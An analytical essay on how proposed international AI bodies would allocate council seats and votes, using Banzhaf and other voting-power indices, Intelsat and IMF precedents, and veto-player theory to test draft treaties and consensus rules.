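Researchers who have drafted AI institutions have mostly named the states they want to seat. A treaty sketch of September 2025 would set up an International Superintelligence Agency with a plenary and an Executive Council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each get a seat but no veto. The plenary would elect the other ten members for two-year terms, with a fair spread of regions. Each member would have one vote, and a majority would decide most questions. Ten members would make a quorum, so six votes could be enough.

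This list presumably appeals because governments already know it. The five are also nuclear powers, so other states could hardly force them into anything. But the list reflects who won the Second World War. Britain, France and Russia are well behind the United States and China in AI, yet they would have guaranteed seats. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which supply essential parts of the chip industry, would have to win elections.

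Scher and colleagues published their draft two months later and cut the council to the United States and China. They argue that decision-making power should reflect "the underlying geopolitical realities". They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Both powers must therefore take part, but other states must also join. Scher and colleagues think the two could bring in nearly all of them by offering security and access to AI infrastructure or, where that fails, by imposing sanctions.

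The second half of that argument makes the small council harder to defend, because if the halt needs every country, every country has something to bargain with, and many would probably ask for a vote. Scher and colleagues expect that the council may grow to include other states "with significant power or specific leverage over AI development". This is the closest any of the three drafts comes to a criterion like the IAEA's, but the two founders would apply it, and either might prefer to keep the council small.

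Forethought's plan is for a joint project to build AGI, so it needs partners more than it needs universal obedience. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply. Forethought favours democracies partly because each would fear domination by the others and insist on checks, and partly because few democratic leaders want to become dictators. It adds that a small group can reach agreement faster, as Intelsat's founders did.

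The author admits that the choice is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to one country making all the decisions. He also accepts that such a project is less likely to include China than one led by the UN, and that leaving China out could lead to a race or a war. Countries that stay outside but stop training the most advanced models would get a share of the equity, limited access to the project's systems and a promise that members will not use AI against their sovereignty, but no votes. Scher and colleagues offer much the same bargain.

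Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would get a seat on the project's board, so a founder could be left without one. The eight smaller founders hold 15% between them, and the plan does not specify how they would divide it. If they divided it by the size of their economies, New Zealand would have roughly 0.2% and the Netherlands just under 1%, although the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Both would still count as founders in the project's major decisions. The author warns that many of his specifics must be wrong, and this one would be easy to fix by giving every founder a seat.

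Taiwan is an awkward case for all three designs. Its largest chipmaker, TSMC, produces most of the world's advanced AI chips, so Taiwan has a better claim to a seat, based on capability, than most of the states in these drafts. China considers Taiwan part of its territory and generally opposes treating it as a state in any international body.

The September sketch reserves no seat for Taiwan. Taiwan clearly has what the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues calls "specific leverage over AI development", but China would be one of the two governments deciding whether to admit it. The treaty would still depend on Taiwan, because inspectors would have to track new chips from the factory.

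Forethought's plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely, and invites it to join later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the Olympic Games. China would not be a founder either, because the author assumes Washington would refuse to admit it. The founders would therefore exclude Taiwan, the most important chip producer, to accommodate a government that might never join, while hoping to persuade the Taiwanese company TSMC to expand production and put their orders first.

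Companies pose a different problem because a handful of them build the most capable AI systems and understand them better than any government does. Neither of the two treaties to halt AI gives companies a seat, which is defensible because they are the main parties the treaties would restrict. Forethought's plan would let companies worth more than a trillion dollars join and buy equity, which would raise money and make the project more acceptable to business. These companies would share the profits, but only countries would vote or sit on the board. The OPCW represents industry less directly, by giving seats to the governments of countries with large chemical industries. A treaty on AI could do something similar for states that host large data centres or chip factories, though this would again reward capability.

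### The AI bodies of 2026

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded by governments in 2026, gives every member a seat on its council. China proposed the Shanghai-based organisation in 2025, and 29 states signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Eight more states signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026).

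China's foreign ministry said on 9 November that China had been the first to ratify the agreement, as reported in Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By then there were 38 founding members. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month.

The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) describes the agreement's decision rules. Article 5 provides for only a Council and a Secretariat. The Council elects its own chair, with regard to geographical balance, and decides in plenary sessions, where at least two thirds of all member states must be present. The members first try for consensus, and if all efforts fail, two thirds of those present and voting can decide.

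If all 38 founders complete their ratifications, the quorum will be 26, and at a meeting of that size 18 votes, fewer than half the members, could carry a decision. No state has a permanent seat or a veto, so China formally has the same vote as Dominica. Magliveras expects the article on quorum and voting to cause some problems early on, presumably because a new organisation may struggle to get two thirds of its members to a meeting.

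States can accept equality more easily here because a seat on this council carries little power over anyone. WAICO's job is to help states exchange AI technology, align their national strategies and run joint research and training, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. A large power risks little by accepting one vote among 38 on such matters, but it would be much more careful with a council that could stop its training runs.

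Open membership has not produced a representative body either. No G7 or EU country signed in July, as The Business Times' *Waico* points out. WAICO thus lacks the United States and all nine of Forethought's founders. The Business Times nevertheless argues that the organisation could shape the way much of the world uses AI, even without formal authority. If so, states that dismissed it may regret not joining.

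The UN General Assembly resolution *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025), adopted on 26 August, set the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's forty members are experts who serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The employer limit stops any one AI company from packing the panel but still allows members who work in industry.

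The Secretary-General proposed all forty panel members after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly approved them as a single list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. A majority of states could seat the panel over the objection of the leading AI power because the panel only assesses evidence and cannot bind anyone. The Assembly would have had much less success appointing inspectors for American data centres this way.

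The United States and China, the two states that Scher and colleagues want on their council, have begun separate talks with each other. In late September 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi met, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents. Beijing's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Business Times interprets the dialogue as a pragmatic attempt to set limits on the two countries' technology contest. The governments planned another exchange by November. The dialogue has no council, and any agreement reached there would not bind other countries.

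## Weighting votes and measuring voting power

A large power might join a council that could stop its training runs if its vote counted for more than other members' votes, even if it would refuse to join with one vote out of 38. The United States has long belonged to organisations that weight votes, including Intelsat and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. But a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Depending on the share needed to pass a decision, a state with 46% of the votes may decide almost everything or may need four allies, and some members may hold votes that can never change a result.

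### Counting the votes that matter

In the earlier example of a council of ten, one big state holds 46 votes and nine small states hold six each. The best-known way to measure their power is the Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who published it in 1965. According to *Voting in the European Union*, Lionel Penrose had already defined and applied it in 1946.

To calculate the index, list every way the members could split into yes and no. Any group of yes-voters large enough to pass a proposal is a winning coalition, and a member is critical to that coalition if the proposal would fail without it. If η*ᵢ* is the number of winning coalitions to which member *i* is critical, its index is

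β*ᵢ* = η*ᵢ* / (η₁ + η₂ + … + η*ₙ*),

so the indices of all the members add up to 100%.

Suppose a proposal needs more than half the votes. The big state is critical whenever at least one small state, but not all nine, votes with it. This happens in 510 of the 512 combinations in which the small states can vote. Each small state is critical in only two cases: when it alone votes with the big state, and when all nine small states vote together against the big state. The states are therefore critical 510 + (9 × 2) = 528 times in total, so the big state's index is 510/528.

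If the threshold rises to two thirds, the big state needs four allies. It is then critical in 382 combinations, and each small state is critical in 56.

| Votes needed | Index of the big state (46% of votes) | Index of each small state (6% of votes) | Can the big state block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 96.6% | 0.4% | No |
| Two thirds | 43.1% | 6.3% | Yes |

With a two-thirds threshold, power happens to match votes closely. The big state has gained a veto, because the nine small states have only 54 votes between them, but its index has more than halved. The index measures how often a state's vote changes the result, and a big state that needs four allies gets its way less often. Drafters should therefore also ask who can block a proposal alone.

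Members with slightly different numbers of votes can have equal power. *Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (2013) gives an example with four members who hold 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes and need 6 to pass a proposal. The members with 3 and 2 votes each have 25% of the voting power, because either can replace the other in any winning coalition.

A member can even be a dummy, which means that its vote never changes the outcome. Luxembourg was one in the Council of the European Economic Community from 1958 until the enlargement of 1973. It held one of the 17 votes, and a proposal from the European Commission needed 12 to pass. Luxembourg could have changed the result only if the other five members had cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them held two or four.

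### The Security Council's 848 winning coalitions

The UN Security Council gives each of its fifteen members one vote, but the veto makes those votes very unequal. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (Rushdi and Rushdi, 2023) calculates how unequal they are, leaving out abstentions for simplicity.

A proposal then passes if all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members vote for it. The ten elected members can vote in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. In 176 of these (1 + 10 + 45 + 120), fewer than four vote yes, which leaves 848 winning coalitions. Every permanent member belongs to all 848 and is critical to each. An elected member is critical only when exactly three of the other nine elected members vote yes, which can happen in C(9, 3) = 84 ways.

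The total is (5 × 848) + (10 × 84) = 5,080. Each permanent member has 848/5,080, or about 16.7%, of the power, and each elected member has 84/5,080, or about 1.65%. The ten elected members together have slightly less power than one permanent member.

The Council's fifteen members can split in 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways, and a proposal passes in about 2.6% of them. Under a simple majority rule, it would pass in half. The difference shows how much agreement the Council's rule requires. It doesn't predict how often resolutions pass in practice, because diplomats usually negotiate a text before voting on it and the calculation leaves out abstentions.

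The 16.7% figure also does not show how rarely even a permanent member's vote can get a proposal passed. That vote changes the result in 848 of the 16,384 ways the other fourteen members can vote, or about 5%. In the remaining cases, another member has usually blocked the proposal already.

Rushdi and Rushdi show that the same rule can be written without mentioning a veto. Each permanent member has seven votes and each elected member has one, and a decision requires 39 of the 45. If one permanent member refuses, the other fourteen members have only 38 votes. A drafter can therefore create a veto by combining a large weight with a high threshold, perhaps without noticing.

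Adding ordinary seats does little to offset a veto. Before the Council grew from eleven members to fifteen in 1965, it had six elected members and needed seven votes to pass a decision. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) finds that the enlargement shifted a small amount of power to the elected members. A permanent member's power index fell from 18.1% to 16.7%, and an elected member's rose from 1.59% to 1.65%. The elected members gained as a group mainly because there were more of them.

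### Other indices and Penrose's square root

The Shapley–Shubik index, an alternative to the Banzhaf index, measures how often a member would turn a coalition into a winning one if members joined one at a time in random order. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) explains that the Banzhaf index measures influence over the result, while the Shapley–Shubik index measures a member's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide. The Banzhaf index therefore seems the better fit for a council that licenses or inspects, and the Shapley–Shubik index might suit one that distributes profits.

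The Deegan–Packel index counts only coalitions with no member to spare and divides the credit for each equally among its members. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) applies it to the Security Council. The three indices disagree wildly about the same fifteen votes:

| Index | Each permanent member | Each elected member | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 19.6% | 0.19% | 105 to 1 |
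| Banzhaf | 16.7% | 1.65% | 10 to 1 |
| Deegan–Packel | 11.1% | 4.4% | 2.5 to 1 |

No argument should therefore rest on the decimals or the exact ratio, but the indices do agree on the order of the members. They can also help compare reforms, provided the drafter remembers what they leave out. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* finds that power becomes less concentrated if the Council requires approval from only four of the five permanent members, and less concentrated still if it adds a sixth permanent member and requires any five. Either change would end the single-member veto, and governments would care about that far more than about the gap between the two scores.

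Penrose asked how votes should be weighted in a council where elected governments vote on behalf of their citizens. One citizen's chance of deciding a national election shrinks roughly with the square root of the population. For citizens everywhere to have equal influence, a government's power in the council should therefore grow with the square root of its country's population. The United States has about 64 times as many people as New Zealand, so under this rule it should have about eight times the power.

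Votes in those proportions do not necessarily give power in the same proportions, because power also depends on the threshold for passing a decision. For the EU, *Voting in the European Union* proposes square-root weights with a threshold of about 62%, at which each country's share of power nearly equals its share of the votes. The rule assumes that each government votes as its citizens wish, and it ignores who owns the technology or could withhold its parts. That omission alone would probably lead China and the United States to reject the rule for AI.

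### What the members want

None of these indices accounts for what the members want. The Banzhaf index treats every split as equally likely, as if each government tossed a coin. Real governments have allies and enemies, and one whose views lie near the middle will decide more votes than one that always votes alone.

On a twelve-member commission with one vote each and a two-thirds rule, every member has the same voting power index, 8.3%. Under such a system in 1946, the Soviet Union would have had the same formal voting power as the United States, but with Poland as its only supporter it would have lost every vote that mattered to it.

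Defenders reply that the index is meant to measure potential power. *Voting in the European Union* states this explicitly and argues that the method suits bodies whose alliances change from issue to issue. A treaty may also outlast the alliances its drafters know, which is a reason to judge the voting rule without regard to them. I find this convincing for a permanent rule, but much less so for the first ten years, when everyone can guess who will vote with whom.

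Drafters can account for political conflicts when they calculate voting power. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) recalculates the Security Council's indices assuming that certain members refuse to vote together. If two elected members refuse, each one's index falls from 1.65% to about 1.50%, while the index of each other elected member rises to about 2.06% and that of each permanent member falls to 16.1%. The changes are small, but a negotiator could use the method to test the blocs that worry her government.

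### How Intelsat limited a majority shareholder

Intelsat's members paid for its satellites and received votes according to how much they expected to use them. They estimated this from international telephone traffic. As Forethought notes, they also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American share because of calls to and from Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the United States began with a 60.1% share.

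New members could receive at most 17% of the votes in total, with every founder giving up the same proportion of its own. Forethought says this kept the American share from ever falling below 50.5%, but reducing a starting share of 60.1% by 17% gives 49.9%. A starting share of about 61% would explain the 50.5% floor. The difference is small, but it determines whether the United States had a permanent majority.

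Fourteen kinds of important decision needed more than a majority. They required the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some European votes. For some of the fourteen, including the budget, contracts and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Europe could therefore delay those decisions for 60 days but could not block them if Canada, Australia and Japan sided with the United States.

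This rule had the advantage of measuring support from the other members directly. A fixed threshold of two thirds, for example, would have required only 6.6% from the allies at the start and more as the American share fell. Under the "plus 12.5%" rule, the support required from the allies stayed at 12.5% whatever happened to the American share.

The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped the United States at 40% of the votes however much it used the system, so it could no longer decide alone even on a simple majority. On important matters the board could act with two thirds of the votes, a rule that would normally have given a member with 40% a veto. To avoid this, the agreements also let a decision pass if all but three of the board's governors supported it, whatever their votes. The United States could then block a decision only if it found enough allies.

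The US government had expected its control to weaken over time. According to Forethought, it accepted this in exchange for a quick agreement and strong control early on, when members would choose the type of satellite. A country leading in AI might accept the same exchange, though not if it expected its lead to grow.

### The IMF's 85% threshold

The IMF bases its votes mainly on quotas, the sums that members commit to the fund, with a small equal allotment for every member. Its most important decisions need 85% of the votes. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* puts the American share at roughly 16% in October 2026, just enough to give the United States a veto over those decisions without any article of the treaty having to name it.

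A veto of this kind depends on a margin of about one percentage point. In 2023, according to DT Next's *The IMF files*, China had a little over 6% of the votes and about 18% of the world economy. Giving China a larger share would mean reducing others' shares because, as former US Treasury official Mark Sobel told the German broadcaster DW, "if somebody rises, somebody has to go down." The United States would lose its veto if its share fell by even two points, but it can block such a change because changing quotas also requires 85% of the votes. The Standard's *China's funding of development institutions is up sharply* reports a similar imbalance at the World Bank, where China's share is less than half of what the economic formula suggests and the United States keeps a veto with around 16%.

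A percentage threshold also needs a carefully defined total. In 2023, IMF members approved a general increase in quotas that would keep their relative shares the same. No member's increase takes effect until members holding at least 85% of total quotas, as they stood on 7 November 2023, have consented in writing (IMF, 2025). Countries providing at least 90% of a separate credit line must also consent.

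This 85% is a share of quotas, not votes. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* gives the American quota share as 17.46% in 2022, about a point above its voting share. The difference doesn't matter for the United States, which can block on either measure, but it would matter for a state with 14.8% on one and 15.2% on the other, which could block on only one of them.

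The fixed date is sensible because later changes cannot move the IMF's target. By contrast, every state that joins the IAEA makes the plan to enlarge its Board harder to bring into force.

A well-defined total doesn't ensure that members act, however. Fitzgerald (2026), in *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop climate plans*, reported in April that the increase had not taken effect and that the IMF's head hoped the US Congress would approve it. The board had granted another six-month extension in November, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), and an IMF paper with the same title (2026) followed in May. The previous reform waited more than five years for Congress, according to Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform*. Since silence counts as refusal, a legislature can exercise its country's veto without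 holding a vote.

### Forethought's 52%

Forethought borrowed heavily from Intelsat for its January 2026 plan to build AGI jointly. The plan allocates votes by equity, of which the United States would hold 52% and the eight other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that stop training frontier models without permission. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

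Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, has all the voting power on them. Every other member is a dummy in the technical sense, as Luxembourg was. Forethought accepts this in exchange for American participation and speed, and relies on a two-thirds requirement to restrain the United States on major decisions.

That restraint would disappear if companies bought all 23%. Their shares carry no votes, so only 77 of the 100 points would count in a vote. The United States would hold 52 of those 77, or 67.5%, which is more than the two thirds it needs to pass the test alone.

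This is simple arithmetic from the published shares, and Forethought does not mention the result. It depends on whether "two thirds" refers to the votes that members can cast or to all the equity, and the plan doesn't specify. Forethought also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership but not as a benefit of good standing, so it is unclear whether the 10% carries votes at all. The possibilities look like this:

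| Who holds the 23% | Total behind the two-thirds test | American share | Does the United States pass alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Votes that can be cast | 52 of 77 (67.5%) | Yes |
| Nobody yet | Votes that can be cast | 52 of 77 (67.5%) | Yes |
| Companies, and the 10% has no votes | Votes that can be cast | 52 of 67 (77.6%) | Yes |
| Countries | Votes that can be cast | 52 of 100 (52%) | No |
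| Companies | All equity | 52 of 100 (52%) | No |

The United States would thus start with two thirds of the votes. It would fall below that share only once countries had bought more than one of the 23 points, or more than eleven if the 10% had no votes.

Measuring against all equity fixes this but creates the opposite problem. The companies' non-voting 23% would in effect count as votes against every proposal. To pass a major decision, members would need 66.7 of the 77 votes that can be cast, or about 87%, which is stricter than the IMF's threshold. The United States and all eight founders together would barely reach it with 67 votes. If countries in good standing withheld their support, any single founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block a major decision.

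When the United States can pass the vote test alone, the only remaining restraint is the requirement that six of the nine founders consent. Forethought's summary includes this requirement, but the draft treaty omits it. With the requirement, the United States has a Banzhaf index of about 25%, and each of the other founders, including New Zealand with its tiny stake, has about 9%. Without it, the American index is 100%.

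The draft treaty counts its own amendment as a major decision, so a United States with two thirds of the votes could rewrite the treaty alone. It could also decide alone that a country was no longer in good standing, and so perhaps remove that country's votes from the total. It could exclude a country that wanted to join and whose investment would have diluted the American share. The timing of share sales is not on the list of major decisions, which suggests that the United States could settle it by simple majority.

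None of this seems intended, since one of Forethought's stated aims is that no single country should control superintelligence. Restoring the founders' condition to the treaty text would solve most of the problem. It would also help to copy Intelsat's method by requiring major decisions to have the American votes plus a set share of other countries' votes.

### Selling votes to the world

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) would give investors the votes that Forethought withholds from them. One or more ordinary companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world would buy shares in them. The government of the host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Bostrom describes this as "basically the status quo", or at least as something the status quo partly resembles.

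His main argument is practical: company law and property rights already exist and investors understand them, whereas a new international body would take years to negotiate. Rich and powerful people abroad would also have money at stake, so they might prefer to protect the project rather than sabotage it. He adds that a purely American state project would exclude about 96% of humanity. Wide shareholding would exclude fewer people, though he concedes that each person in a poor country would have very little influence.

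But a few people can control a company that many people own. To illustrate how a company could separate profits from votes, Bostrom suggests three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Founders and other key parties might get the 1,000-vote shares. If one share in a thousand carried 1,000 votes and the rest carried one each, the holders of the 1,000-vote shares would own 0.1% of the company and outvote everyone else by 1,000 to 999.

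He also suggests a cap on how much any single country could buy, perhaps 20%. With share classes like these, a cap on shares would do little to limit votes, so it would have to apply to votes as well.

Bostrom's answer to concentrated control relies partly on a check outside shareholder voting. Under what he calls a dual veto, either the company or the host government could stop a project, whereas a government project needs only the government's approval. This protects foreign shareholders less than it might appear to. They cannot overrule Washington if it forbids a system, and a foreign government with 20% of ordinary shares may be unable to stop a deployment that Washington and the controlling shareholders support. Intelsat's European members had more leverage than that over a launch contract, at least for 60 days.

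The distribution of votes in a listed company also isn't fixed. Its stock trades daily, so a distribution that looked safe when the company listed could look quite different a year later. A treaty can at least require its members' consent before their voting weights change.

### Checks before signing

Drafters can test a weighted rule with a spreadsheet, in roughly this order:

1. Write down what total each threshold is measured against: all shares, shares that can vote, votes cast, or members. Fix the date if the total can change.
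2. Recalculate every member's share at each stage of enlargement or share sales, including the day the treaty takes effect. Keep the decimals when a share is close to a threshold.
3. For each kind of decision, find who can pass it alone, who can block it alone and whose vote can never matter.
4. Repeat the count with the alliances that members actually expect, since an equal index is little use to a state that everyone else votes against.
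5. Look for any decision that lets a member change the total in its own favour, for instance by suspending a voter or choosing who may buy shares.
6. Check that every condition in the summary also appears in the treaty text.

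## Choosing a majority or a veto for each kind of decision

A council can set a different threshold for each kind of decision, however it counts its members' votes. The IAEA's Board settles most questions by simple majority but needs two thirds to approve a budget or appoint a director-general. Drafters who want to do the same must decide which decisions warrant a high threshold despite its drawbacks, and which a single member should be able to veto.

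### Being outvoted and failing to agree

The standard theory comes from *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in which the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked what voting rule people would choose before they knew which questions would come up. Econlib's *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* reproduces their chapter on the first of two factors in that choice, the harm a member can expect from decisions that others make against its will. This expected harm falls as the rule requires more members to agree, and it reaches zero under unanimity because no member will consent to being harmed.

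The second cost is the time and bargaining that agreement takes. It grows with the number of members who must agree, and grows fastest near unanimity, where each of the last few can hold out for a better deal. Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making* says dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if this were the only cost. Econlib's *The Rule of Unanimity* argues that a rational person would always want unanimity if bargaining were free. The best rule is the *k* that minimizes *E*(*k*) + *D*(*k*), where *E*(*k*) is the expected cost of being outvoted when *k* members must agree and *D*(*k*) is the cost of getting them to agree.

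The best voting threshold *k* depends on the decision. A simple majority is enough to set the date of a meeting, because a state loses almost nothing if it is outvoted. But letting inspectors copy military data could do a state serious harm, and it might sensibly accept months of haggling to avoid being outvoted on that.

Unanimity lets each state block decisions that would harm it, but a state can also be harmed by something the council fails to stop. Unanimity therefore protects every member only where the treaty's default, which applies when the council makes no decision, is already safe.

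Another argument for unanimity applies where nobody can enforce an international body's decisions, because an outvoted state can then carry on as before. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026), a study of consensus that draws on Antarctic diplomacy, cites a result by the economists Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli that members of such a body must want to respect the voting rule itself, and that unanimity may be the only rule they will respect.

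This is a serious objection to majority rule, but it is much stronger for some decisions than others. A vote ordering a government to shut down its own data centre depends on that government's cooperation, whereas the secretariat can itself carry out a vote to publish a report, hire an inspector or spend money already in the bank. Majorities can safely decide more of the matters that the secretariat can carry out itself.

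Actual organisations roughly fit these arguments. The political scientists Daniel Blake and Autumn Payton examined about 300 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, and found that small ones and those concerned with security were more likely to require unanimity. Bargaining is easier among a few members, and being outvoted on security can do a member serious harm.

### More vetoes, less change

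In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. He shows that adding a veto player never enlarges the set of changes that all of them would accept, and usually shrinks it. The set shrinks more if the new player disagrees strongly with the others, and doesn't shrink at all if the new player's preferences lie between those of the existing players.

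Suppose three states each hold a veto over changes to a limit on AI training, currently 10²⁴ FLOP. They prefer limits of 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The first two would veto any increase and the third would veto any reduction, so the limit stays where it is. Adding a fourth veto holder that prefers 3 × 10²³ FLOP would not change this result.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen threefold each year. If that continues and every state wants to hold capability steady, each state's preferred limit also falls threefold a year. The most permissive state's preference takes about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3) to fall from 10²⁵ to the existing limit of 10²⁴, and that state will not accept any reduction until then. By that time, the strictest state wants a limit near 10²¹. If another veto holder starts out preferring 10²⁶, the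 wait doubles to 4.2 years.

In this example the group can move only as fast as the most permissive state allows, even if fifty others want to move faster. van Elteren and Kleshnina reach a similar result in their model of consensus. Each member blocks any proposal more demanding than its own limit, so the lowest limit binds the whole group, regardless of how many members object.

### Honest mistakes

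A veto holder can also be wrong. If each of a council's *n* members mistakenly objects to a sound proposal 5% of the time, independently of the others, a unanimity rule wrongly blocks a share of 1 − 0.95ⁿ of sound proposals. If dangerous proposals fool each member half the time, again independently, which is a deliberately pessimistic assumption, unanimity wrongly permits a share of 0.5ⁿ of them.

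| Members | Unanimity wrongly blocks | Unanimity wrongly permits | Two thirds wrongly blocks | Two thirds wrongly permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| 15 | 54% | 0.003% | 0.005% | 15% |
| 35 | 83% | About 1 in 34 billion | Almost never | 2% |

With two members, a two-thirds majority and unanimity are the same rule, since two thirds of two rounds up to two. A council of 35 that requires unanimity will reject five sound proposals in six if each member independently errs one time in twenty. But it will extremely rarely approve a proposal it should reject.

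A council of fifteen may do better with a rule just short of unanimity. If it can act over a single objection, it blocks 17% of sound proposals, compared with 54% under unanimity, and permits about 0.05% of dangerous ones. This rule doesn't help a council of two, because overriding one objection would let either member act alone.

These figures fall if governments all rely on the same secretariat report. If the report misleads them about 5% of sound proposals, they all object to the same ones, so unanimity blocks 5% whether the council has two members or 35. If the 35 members vote in five disciplined blocs that err independently, unanimity blocks 23%. The 83% figure is therefore close to a worst case for honest error.

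The figures in the reassuring column worsen far more when members make the same mistakes. If fifteen governments all trust the same safety test, and the test misses the danger half the time, they wrongly permit half of the dangerous proposals, as a single government would, instead of 0.003%. Drafters who rely on unanimity for safety should make sure that members gather and judge some of the evidence separately. Scher and colleagues provide for this by having the United States and China each run its own verification effort, although both would also receive the same data from the technical secretariat.

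The Antarctic Treaty allows a rough check on the arithmetic. Each of its 29 consultative parties, the states with decision-making rights, can block a measure. If each objected independently 5% of the time, only 23% of proposals would pass. Van Elteren and Kleshnina classified 366 working papers submitted since 1991. The parties adopted 80% of the proposals to revise an existing arrangement at the meeting where they were submitted, and 38% of the proposals for new ones. If objections were independent, an 80% pass rate would require each party to object less than 1% of the time.

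This is only a loose test, because diplomats probably don't submit proposals they expect to fail, and nobody knows which of the proposals were sound. Part of the gap between revisions and new arrangements exists because many revisions are scheduled reviews of management plans. Adjusting for the type of agenda, the period and the kind of site reduces the gap from 42 percentage points to 28.

Some rejected proposals are only delayed. Among proposals that the researchers could follow for two meetings, 97% of revisions and 83% of new arrangements led to an adopted measure. In the toy model, if members judge a sound proposal afresh at each meeting, a council of fifteen rejects it twice in a row only 29% of the time.

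Proposing a measure again does not help when a member's objection is settled. In 2022, every member of the Antarctic Treaty's environmental committee except China supported special protection for emperor penguins. In 2026, China still called this protection premature, now with Russia's support. In the years between, China co-sponsored a revised plan for a single penguin colony, which passed.

A single member's veto does the least harm when the rejected proposal, such as a permit request, can come back later. It does more harm when it blocks an urgent order to stop an experiment, because the experiment may be over before the council meets again.

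### What consensus conceals

In the model by van Elteren and Kleshnina, a member blocks a proposal it dislikes only if the immediate gain from blocking exceeds the value of the future cooperation it expects to lose. A member who stays silent may mildly approve or strongly disapprove, and the minutes don't show which.

In 2008 the United States asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, to let suppliers trade with India's civil nuclear industry. This required an exemption from the group's guidelines, which since 1992 had required most buyers to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear activities. India had not done so and had never joined the NPT. At a first meeting in August, Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and several others asked for tighter conditions. The United States revised its text and lobbied governments hard, and India publicly repeated its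 promise not to test nuclear weapons. On 6 September the group's 45 members adopted the exemption by consensus.

None of the 45 objected, though a single objection would have preserved the stricter rule. A cautious default with 45 veto holders was therefore less secure than it looks on paper. The doubters may have decided that the new text and India's promise were good enough, or may have been unwilling to defy Washington alone, but we can't tell which from the consensus itself.

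China had the same formal veto as Austria but was in a much better position to use it. When India applied to join the group in 2016, with American support, China objected that India was outside the NPT, and the group did not admit India that year or in the years that followed. van Elteren and Kleshnina cite a similar finding by the legal scholar Richard Steinberg that consensus in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the WTO, concealed the greater bargaining power of the largest members.

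Admission is especially sensitive in a consensus body, because each new member gets a veto. Had India joined, it could have kept out its rival Pakistan, which had applied at about the same time. Existing members therefore have reason to be stricter about admitting a state than about giving it an exemption, which they can try to withdraw later.

The Antarctic study uses a simple model to explain why opponents let demanding proposals pass. Two members take turns making proposals. A proposal of size *x* gives its proposer *x* and takes *x* from the other member, who loses *c* by vetoing it. If a veto would end all real cooperation, a member will tolerate proposals up to *c*(1 + *δ*), where *δ* is the value it puts on the next round relative to this one. With *c* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.8, it accepts anything up to 0.9.

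However, neither member wants to end cooperation, so the threat to do so after a veto is not credible. Both can foresee that the next proposer will do better by asking for something modest than by asking for nothing, and that the other will accept any proposal up to 0.5. Proposals between 0.5 and 0.9 therefore lose the support that the threat gave them. The two can still agree at every meeting, but on less ambitious measures. The model is abstract and its numbers are invented, though the pattern fits a body that can agree on measures for one penguin colony but not for the species.

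### When supporters go round a veto

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a forum of 65 states that negotiates arms treaties, also decides by consensus. In August 1996, after more than two years of negotiation, India blocked the text of the nuclear test ban treaty. India objected that the text set no timetable for nuclear disarmament and that the treaty could not take effect without India's ratification.

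Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. On 10 September the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against and five states abstaining. India's veto had delayed the treaty by a few weeks.

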